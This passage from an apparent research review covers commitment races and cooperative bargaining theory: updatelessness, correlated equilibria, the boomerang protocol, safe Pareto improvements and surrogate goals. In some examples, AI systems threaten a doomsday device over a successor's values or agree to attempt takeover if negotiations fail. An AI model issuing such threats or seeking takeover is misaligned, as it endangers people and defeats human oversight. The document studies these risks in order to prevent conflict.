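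Another reader suggested conditional commitments, such as Ann committing to go straight unless she meets an agent of some specified kind. Kokotajlo answered that she would still have to work out which exceptions to allow. While doing so, she may realise that some drivers will go straight whatever she commits to, and if she is a coward, she will make an exception for them.

Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai thought the answer might be that everyone races as cleverly as they can, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he could not resolve, and said he had only described properties a solution would need.

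Kokotajlo also came to doubt that any simple algorithm in the family of CDT, EDT and UDT would do well among many different agents that learn about each other and can modify themselves. He thought many people might do better than the best such algorithm, because they have inherited norms of fairness and defences against exploitation. He suggested studying how those norms have worked in the past. He also suggested that an AI system could keep learning in general but delay thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain. He remained optimistic overall, partly because an agent that expects others to have defences against exploitation has less reason to bully them.

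Dai was less hopeful. He pointed out that people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and that AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may be no better at resisting them.

### Deciding early and learning more

Soto argued in 2024 that updateless choice does not solve the problem of commitment races. He introduces updateless choice with a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks Ann for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Once Ann knows that the coin has landed heads, paying only costs her money. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), so under UDT she pays.

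The predictor could instead use a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. If Ann works out the digit and acts on it, she may lose the benefit of the policy. But knowing mathematics helps her in many other situations, and a general rule against using what she works out would leave her worse off in those. Soto sees a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of fixing a policy beforehand.

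In Chicken, if Ann lets her action depend on Ben's, she avoids a crash, but he can make her swerve by going straight. If she ignores what he does, he loses that power, but she may crash. As the table shows, her best policy depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to go straight regardless of what she does. If Ann and Ben each think there is a one-half chance that the other will do so, each does best on average by always going straight. They then crash, even though both chose correctly given their priors.

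If Ann tries to improve her estimate before choosing, Ben may be able to exploit her, because even a rough guess about his strategy involves learning about him, and he may foresee how she will react to it. Soto argues that she can't avoid this by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision will either depend on what she has learned or make no use of it.

Greater intelligence may not help either. A smarter Go player beats humans more easily, but has no easier time against a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, and also to get a little more than their share. Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligent systems would easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without falling into commitment races. He was unsure whether agents that stake everything on their prior would outlast those that always adapt, since the first can lose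 badly and the second can lose their resources to exploiters.

### Agents that never regret learning

Soto had described an updateless agent as afraid of information. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent can learn anything, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty is that the agent must decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

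Another reader argued that a race requires agents that can be harmed by true information about each other's commitments, so designers should build agents that information cannot harm. Whenever an agent calculates that it would be better off not knowing something, it should treat this as a fault in its policy and fix it. At worst, it could act as it would have without the information.

For Chicken, this reader proposed that the drivers first try to agree on a coin toss to decide who swerves. With the payoffs used here, each would get 2.5 on average, which is less than the 3 each would get if both swerved. But neither gains by disobeying the coin if the other obeys it. If Ben has already committed to going straight, Ann should go straight often enough to make him regret it.

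Soto replied that an agent can be sure of never regretting what it learns only if its prior fixes its whole policy. The agent then keeps any mistakes in that prior, so Ann could judge information harmless and still be wrong about Ben. The proposal also has Ann enforce her own idea of a good outcome, and Ben may punish her for that. The two sides came close to agreeing that a design could work well for agents with suitable priors, although none can work for every prior.

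A third participant suggested that agents should change their policies in response to their own calculations but not their observations. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that other agents could still exploit them. If Ann works out that Ben is certain to go straight, she swerves and gets 1. The participant was willing to give up some value because this approach at least avoids the crash.

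### Changing a prior that left something out

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, examined what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility missing from its prior. Being unaware of a possibility differs from being uncertain about it. Someone playing a board game may be unsure which card comes next, but may also be unaware that a certain rule exists.

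In their version of Chicken, Ben predicts Ann's policy and moves first. Ann gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves to avoid him, and −10 if they crash. At first it has not occurred to her that Ben might do anything except respond to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever he does and expects him to swerve. Instead he goes straight, and she realises that some drivers might do so whatever her policy is.

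A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given to such drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best. If that probability is *c*, always going straight is worth −10*c* and swerving when Ben goes straight is worth −1, so Ann swerves if *c* is above one tenth. With the payoffs in the rest of the report, she would swerve only if *c* were above three quarters, because the crash is less bad relative to the gain from winning.

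Ann only corrects her starting point and does not count Ben's move as evidence about which kind of driver he is. An ordinary Ben can exploit this. If he predicts that going straight will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve, he goes straight. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Ann would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy under the corrected prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the version that can be exploited. They leave open how to set the corrected probabilities and when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. One possible reason to do so is that others might find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. In that case, agents would again be under pressure to stop thinking early.

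Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) starts from a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns a week later and asks for money again based on the same coin toss. An updateless agent already knows the result, but it still decides using its original prior, which gives the coin an even chance of landing either way, so it has the same reason to pay as before. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

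### Whether the other side reasons alike

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two drivers cannot presume their choices are linked, even if they have similar priors. If each did treat the other's choice as linked to their own, they could avoid a crash. He distinguished problems where everyone prefers the same alternative, such as Trip and the Prisoner's Dilemma, from bargaining problems such as Chicken. Conditional commitments can solve the first kind, but in Chicken the two sides may insist on different good outcomes.

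He considers the proposal that every agent make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He thinks that, even if the agents agree about what is fair, the proposal solves the problem only if nearly all of them adopt it or the others adapt to those who do. He doubts either is guaranteed.

If agents commit before they communicate, the first possibility requires them to decide in much the same way and to know that they do. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different approximations. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents and so reached different conclusions about what works. They may have to bargain before they are intelligent enough to converge on a common method.

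The second possibility requires Ben to adapt to Ann's policy. But Ann refuses to adapt to his, because she doesn't want to be exploited, and he may refuse for the same reason. So two updateless agents that don't respond to each other's demands are playing simultaneous Chicken again. If each thinks the other will probably swerve, both go straight and crash.

A strong enough link between their choices would prevent this. Like the agents that expect others to resemble them, Ann swerves if she treats her choice as evidence about Ben's and thinks the two will probably match. But Ben must also believe in the link, and he has a reason to weaken it if he expects to win by reasoning independently of her.

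Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a rival's decision to commit depends on how others would respond. If it does, Ann can discourage Ben from committing by being the kind of driver who would not give in. Otherwise, standing firm only makes a crash more likely. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to take each other's responses into account, but DiGiovanni and Soto see no guarantee that they will, especially if they commit early.

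DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness would help an agent that had overlooked another standard of fairness, as the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example may have done. It does not help an agent that knows both standards and still expects to gain by insisting on its own. He nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because aggressive demands are usually riskier than fair ones.

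### A solution and its author's second thoughts

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would face no real time pressure, because an agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and reads its commitment. Until then, it can take as long as it likes to choose a sensible demand. The paper also argued that very simple agents that commit at once are either too stupid to matter or were created by more intelligent agents, which are the real bargaining partners.

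The post also proposed a rule so that small mistakes would cause only small losses. Suppose two sides each demand 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. The losses are much larger when the demands overlap more. If both demanded 60 percent and applied the rule in the same way, each would keep only 20 percent.

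The author qualified the argument twice within days. On 13 April the author still gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working, but noted that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Ann commits to going straight, except that she swerves for drivers who locked their wheels without considering how she would respond. Against those drivers she gets 1 instead of 0. The exception cannot have encouraged them, because they never considered it, so she seems to have every reason to add it. But if many drivers add it, drivers can win by locking their wheels without thinking, and this restarts the commitment race.

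A reader replied that refusing to yield punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding. If thoughtless commitments benefited the agents that made them, more agents would make them, and others would learn to expect and refuse them. The author thought this might be right if simpler agents can be influenced by what more complex ones would do. By then the author was defending the narrower claim that the rule could stop a small overlap from ending in disaster.

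*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a race that does not depend on simulations. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. The agenda therefore favours developing cooperative kinds of commitment before other kinds.

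Putting off all commitments can also mean missing good deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share uncertainty. For example, if Ann and Ben each have an even chance of winning a prize, both may want to agree beforehand to split it. Once they know who has won, the winner no longer has a selfish reason to share.

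## Ways to avoid or soften a collision, 2013 to 2026

If races to commit are a real danger, as Kokotajlo argued, agents need a way to keep their commitments from clashing or to make a clash less harmful. Every method proposed so far requires the two sides to share something beforehand, such as a coin, a record of who committed first, or a way of reading each other's programs.

### A coin that both drivers obey

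The coin toss proposed in the debate about commitment races gives each driver 2.5 on average, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

The loser of the coin toss obeys the result because going straight would cause a crash. Nobody has to enforce it, as long as both players saw the coin and each expects the other to follow it. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a signal links the players' actions and no player gains by ignoring it while the others follow it.

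Private instructions can do slightly better. Suppose a referee picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both swerve, only Ann swerves, or only Ben swerves) and tells each driver only their own part. If Ann hears "swerve", Ben is equally likely to have heard either instruction. She gets 2 on average whether she obeys or goes straight, so she has no reason to disobey. If she hears "go straight", she knows Ben will swerve. Each driver averages about 2.67. But the referee must keep the instructions secret, because a driver who learned that both were to swerve would go straight.

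The drivers may disagree about which coin to use. A coin that lets Ben win 80 percent of the time gives him 3.4 and Ann 1.6, and the loser of each toss still has a reason to obey the result. Any coin that lets Ann win between one third and two thirds of the time gives both drivers more than the mixed equilibrium does, so each can hold out for the coin in that range that favours them most. If Ann follows one fair coin and Ben follows another, their actions are unrelated, and they get 2 each and crash as often as they would without coins. A coin is also useless if Ben locks his wheel before the toss.

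Agreeing on a more abstract procedure can raise the same problem. Ann and Ben might resolve to keep the commitments they would have made before knowing who would be Ann and who would be Ben. But there may be several natural ways to describe that imagined starting point. If one description suits Ann better, she has a reason to commit to it early.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Ann can also act on her own standard of fairness without agreeing on one with Ben. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

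He applies the same principle to a demand for 6 out of 10, which he would accept just under five sixths of the time. Shlomi states the general rule, which is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other side would have done better with a fair one. If Ann and Ben play an ultimatum game over €10 and Ann thinks €5 is fair, she accepts a demand for *d* euros (*d* > 5) with a probability just under 5/*d*. Ben then averages just under €5 however much more than €5 he demands, but Ann's average falls as his demand rises.

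| Ben demands | Chance that Ann accepts | Ann's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 100% | €5.00 | €0 |
| €6 | 83% | €3.33 | €1.67 |
| €7 | 71% | €2.14 | €2.86 |
| €8 | 62% | €1.25 | €3.75 |
| €9 | 56% | €0.56 | €4.44 |

Refusing every unfair offer would also deter Ben from exploiting her. But if he sincerely thought €6 was his fair share and insisted on it, she would get nothing.

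Yudkowsky's original example uses worse bargains instead of probabilities. Two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. Ann thinks 12 each is fair, while Ben thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. If she accepted his division, others would have a reason to claim unusual standards of fairness. She can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Ben, because he gets less than the 12 she considers fair. Both still get more than the 8 they would get by always defecting. Each agent can list bargains that start with the one it considers fair and get worse for both, and they can settle where the lists meet.

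Graded refusal is costly when two people disagree about what is fair, even if neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose Ben believes that he deserves €6 and Ann €4, while Ann believes in an equal split. When Ben proposes his split, Ann refuses one time in six, and they lose €1.67 on average. When Ann proposes an equal split, Ben thinks she is taking €5 when she deserves €4, so he refuses one time in five, and they lose €2 on average.

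One reader of the post suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. Ann would get €4 and Ben €5, so together they would lose only €1. Claiming more would not change a side's own share, so neither could gain by it. But Ben could claim more to lower Ann's share out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything himself. Yudkowsky added that if there were no penalty for exaggerating, a single person who accepted anything would give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

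The refusals therefore have to cost the other side something, and the more responders there are who accept anything, the more often the others have to refuse. If one responder in ten accepts anything, Ben gains €1 from that person by demanding €6. Each of the other nine must then make him lose at least 11 cents on average, which means accepting about 81 percent of the time instead of 83.

Yudkowsky assumed that the agents already had some "magical" definition of a fair result, since there is no natural way to compare one agent's payoffs with another's. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalised the idea in 2017, likewise starts by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes. Ann must also take Ben's alternatives into account, because he loses little from a refusal if he can get the same deal elsewhere. Finally, Ben must know how Ann will respond before he makes his demand. If both bind themselves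 to demands at the same moment, graded refusal comes too late to influence either demand.

### Commitments that can come back

The *boomerang protocol* deals with this last case by giving every commitment a trial period. Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window, but it flies back a minute later, and she can catch it or let it go. The protocol needs a system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each side made its commitment and then enforces it. The protocol has three basic rules.

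1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. Until then, its maker can still decide to withdraw it.
2. The maker submits this final decision in a sealed form before the period ends and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A final decision may depend on another person's only if that person's commitment came first.

Suppose Ann throws out her steering wheel, and Ben throws out his a second later, before he has noticed. During the next minute, both find out that their commitments clash and that hers came first. Only Ben may submit the decision "I withdraw if Ann doesn't". If he does, he swerves and gets 1, and she gets 4. Decisions are sealed so that Ann and Ben don't race again, this time to show each other that their decisions are final.

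Under a fourth rule, Ben can offer to let Ann make her decision depend on a later one of his, so that they can bargain. In one example, winning is worth 10, and swerving means driving into a shrubbery, a loss of 20. Ben offers to stop his car, declare Ann the braver driver and pay her 1 if she withdraws. She gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

The protocol still leaves a race at the start, since the first driver to commit gets 4 and the second gets 1. The drivers can now run this race without crashing, but the faster one always wins, whereas a coin toss would give both a chance. Other races may start later. Submitting a final decision early suggests that a driver does not plan to withdraw, so both may hurry to submit unless another rule makes them wait. Ann could also announce her decision and pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it. Ben would then believe her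 before the period ended, although nobody could prove what the sealed decision was.

Ben may also refuse to withdraw, because he hopes Ann will or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. And both can bind themselves outside the system, where there is no trial period. The protocol therefore depends on nearly everyone using the same system, and perhaps on penalties for those who don't.

A simpler idea is a commitment that lapses whenever it clashes with another. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that this leaves the committed side open to exploitation. If Ben can see that Ann will drop her demand when it clashes with his, he can safely demand more, so she may prefer a commitment with no such exception. The boomerang protocol limits this problem by letting only the later side react.

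### Replacing the crash but keeping the bargaining

If the two sides cannot prevent a collision, they may be able to make it less harmful, but this can backfire. Suppose new brakes soften the crash, so that each driver gets 0.5 from it instead of 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver now goes straight two thirds of the time instead of half, which lowers the average payoff from 2 to about 1.67. If they had kept going straight half the time, the average payoff would have risen to about 2.13.

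A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) softens the bad outcomes while leaving the bargaining as it was. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who send representatives to play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight a war over territory. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

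DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI for players who submit programs that can read each other. Let *p* be the pair of programs the players would have used, and let *f* be a change to both programs. The change is an SPI if

*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for each player *i* and every pair *p*,

where *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, and if at least one player gains for at least one pair. It is safe because it holds for every pair, so the players don't need to know how they would otherwise have played.

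One way to construct an SPI is a *token game*, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) applies to a dispute over a seaway. The players first commit to real actions for each combination of labels, then choose labels, which have no other effect. Each combination stands for an outcome of the original game and leads to one that is better for the players. Players should choose the label that matches the action they would have chosen in the original game, so they can expect to gain whatever that action would have been. The commitments only have to be ones that others can check afterwards, for example in court. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds such SPIs quickly when the number of players is fixed.

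Labels alone cannot improve Chicken with the payoffs used here. Its three outcomes without a crash leave no room for both drivers to gain, so they must stay the same. Changing only the crash would make going straight more attractive, as the brakes did. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study token games in which players can also destroy some of their payoff, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. They propose judging each method by how often it yields an SPI in randomly generated games.

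### Programs that renegotiate

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' method, programs renegotiate after a clash. Ann starts with a default program, which makes the demands she would have made anyway. She puts it inside a larger program that works as follows.

1. If Ben's program does not renegotiate, run the default program.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
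3. If both larger programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, do what the default programs would have done.

Suppose Ann and Ben use such programs to arrange a meeting. Meeting on Monday is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, Tuesday is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and Wednesday is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different days, Ann and Ben don't meet and both get 0. Ann's default program chooses Monday because she expects Ben to give way, and Ben's chooses Tuesday because he expects Ann to. If both larger programs propose Wednesday when the defaults clash, each player gets 1 instead of 0.

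But if Ann's program proposes Monday after a clash and Ben's proposes Tuesday, the original dispute returns. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, choosing one that no other outcome there beats for both players. Ann can list Monday along with every outcome that is worse than Monday for both players, so she can settle for less without giving up her chance of Monday. Her set can also depend on Ben's program, so she adds a poor outcome only when she would otherwise get something worse.

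With such programs, each player can get at least their lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. This is 1 for each player in the meeting example. It is also 1 in Chicken, where a driver gets it by swerving while the other goes straight. A clash therefore leaves neither player worse off than giving in completely would have.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players never expect to lose by making their programs flexible enough for this guarantee. The outcomes that Ann adds never give Ben more than what he would have got anyway or his guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher, so he has no reason to respond by shrinking his own set at her expense. The result requires only that each player does what is best according to their own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong, so the players don't have to be in a Nash equilibrium.

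The assumptions about those beliefs are strong. Ann must be certain that Ben's program will not punish hers for being willing to renegotiate or for accepting more outcomes. She must choose flexibility when it makes no difference to her expected payoff. The programs must also be able to read each other exactly, and the players must submit them simultaneously. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even then, some beliefs keep the players from doing better than the guaranteed minimum.

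In Chicken, the guarantee could make both drivers worse off if it changed how they bargain. Suppose the programs replace a crash with an outcome worth 1 to each. If Ann swerves, Ben gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving, and if she goes straight, he gets 1 either way. He therefore never does worse by going straight, and neither does she. If both always go straight, they get 1 each, half what they got in the mixed equilibrium. If they go straight half the time, as before, they average 2.25 each.

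### What would make agents agree to an SPI

In an agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni considers conditions that would prevent this. Under *participation independence*, Ann makes the same demands as she would have if Ben had refused to take part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, she makes the same demands as she would have if she had known beforehand that he would refuse. For example, she might demand 60 percent whether or not Ben takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't. She then meets the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open which condition Ben should insist on.

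Neither condition stops Ben from responding to Ann's use of SPIs by opting out and bargaining harder. The 2025 paper assumes that Ann does not expect this. DiGiovanni now notes that agents may judge each other by rough signs, such as whether they use SPIs at all, because they fear that more detailed information would make them exploitable. He also reports a flaw in the paper's method for announcing sets. The method offers the fallback outcome to anyone who uses the same kind of program, so an opponent loses little by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but he has not confirmed it formally. Later in 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk discussed whether an agent might opt out to signal that it is aggressive.

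An SPI can also leave much of a conflict in place. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under their renegotiation programs, both systems keep their demands and agree only that, if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device.

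*Surrogate goals* are another kind of SPI. Ann gives her AI system an extra goal that she does not herself care about, and has it yield to threats against this goal as readily as it would to threats against her real interests. If Ben finds it slightly easier to carry out threats against the extra goal, he will make those instead. He gets as many concessions as before, but when he carries out a threat, Ann loses nothing she values.

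This may work only if she adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, Ben may suspect that she chose tougher demands because she knew his threats would no longer hurt her. SPIs could therefore create their own time pressure. Developers could also rule out SPIs by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

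DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but not with overwhelming probability. The agenda includes testing when current models recommend commitments that would rule SPIs out, studying the incentives further, and preparing AI assistants for the research. So far, he has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material.

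### Contracts and the order of commitments

Smart contracts can help players coordinate. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's contract does this by starting everyone at the highest investment. But smart contracts also let players make threats that depend on each other's contracts. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) ask which games have the same outcome with or without such threats.

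They illustrate the problem with the letters that each new British prime minister writes to the country's submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation can deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then cause an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain could commit first, it could promise not to retaliate if its enemies promised the same, and to attack them pre-emptively if they didn't.

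Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments one after another, in any order. In one game that is not resilient, Ben has a coin that he can keep or give to Ann, and Ann can then destroy them both. Normally Ben keeps the coin, because Ann would not carry out a threat to destroy them both. If she can commit to doing so unless she gets the coin, he gives it to her.

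A game is resilient if its equilibrium is everyone's favourite outcome. Trip is therefore resilient when Ann moves first and Ben sees her move. Chicken is not resilient when played in the same order, because Ben can commit to going straight before Ann moves, which makes her swerve. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not resilient either, but there Ben's commitment can help both players. If he commits to matching Ann's move, both cooperate.

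Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two contracts for online sales, both designed to protect the buyer and the seller.

- In the first, both traders leave a deposit, and the contract checks a digital fingerprint of the item if the buyer complains. The seller can commit to sending a wrong item unless the buyer commits to complaining about the right one. If the item is worth more to the buyer than the price and deposit together, the buyer complies and loses the deposit. The seller gains nothing, so the attack requires a seller who will do harm when it is free.
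- In the second, an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes settles complaints. A false complaint might cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to force one.

Only the second contract is resilient. The attack on the first works only if the buyer can also make commitments, because the seller has to force the buyer into one. If only one trader can commit, both contracts are safe.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a resilient game stays resilient when fewer players can commit. Giving another player the power to commit can sometimes defeat a threat, but only if that player does not have to commit last.

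There is a fast way to check a two-player game for resilience if both players see all earlier moves. With three or more players and possibly hidden moves, the problem is *NP-hard*, even if only one player can commit. A fast method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. With no limit on the number of players, the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Designers may therefore be able to check a simple sale between two people but not a large market.

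### Learning to commit together

People design the commitments in all these proposals, but in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make their own. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others propose and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the system enforces the plan; otherwise, each agent acts freely.

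In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, for a combined total of −2. Without a joint commitment, they learned to defect. Agents trained separately, with no way to commit, also ended up defecting.

Zhu and colleagues then tested larger groups in a public-good game. The pot is worth one and a half times what the players put in, but each player does best by contributing nothing. During training for this test, they also penalised agents for proposing plans that left anyone worse off than acting freely would.

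| Players | Joint plans accepted | Total payoff | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.49 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.99 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.66 | 32 hours |

The larger groups almost always agreed on a plan, but not on the best one. If the players share the pot equally and each can contribute 1, full contribution would earn a group of five a total of 2.5 and a group of ten a total of 5. Judging by the totals, about one player in five contributed nothing in the groups of five, and about one in four in the groups of ten.

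In another game, one player could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no deal within a single round could help both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each averaged 0.5 per round instead of 0.

None of these games was Chicken. In Chicken, if drivers who failed to agree would play the mixed equilibrium, worth 2 each, both would gain by committing to a plan where both swerve, worth 3 each. A coin toss cannot achieve this, because each driver would want to break the plan without enforcement. But if Ann expects Ben to swerve when the talks fail, she expects 4 from refusing, so she rejects the plan. She can also lock her wheel before the talks begin, because the system binds only drivers who choose to commit.
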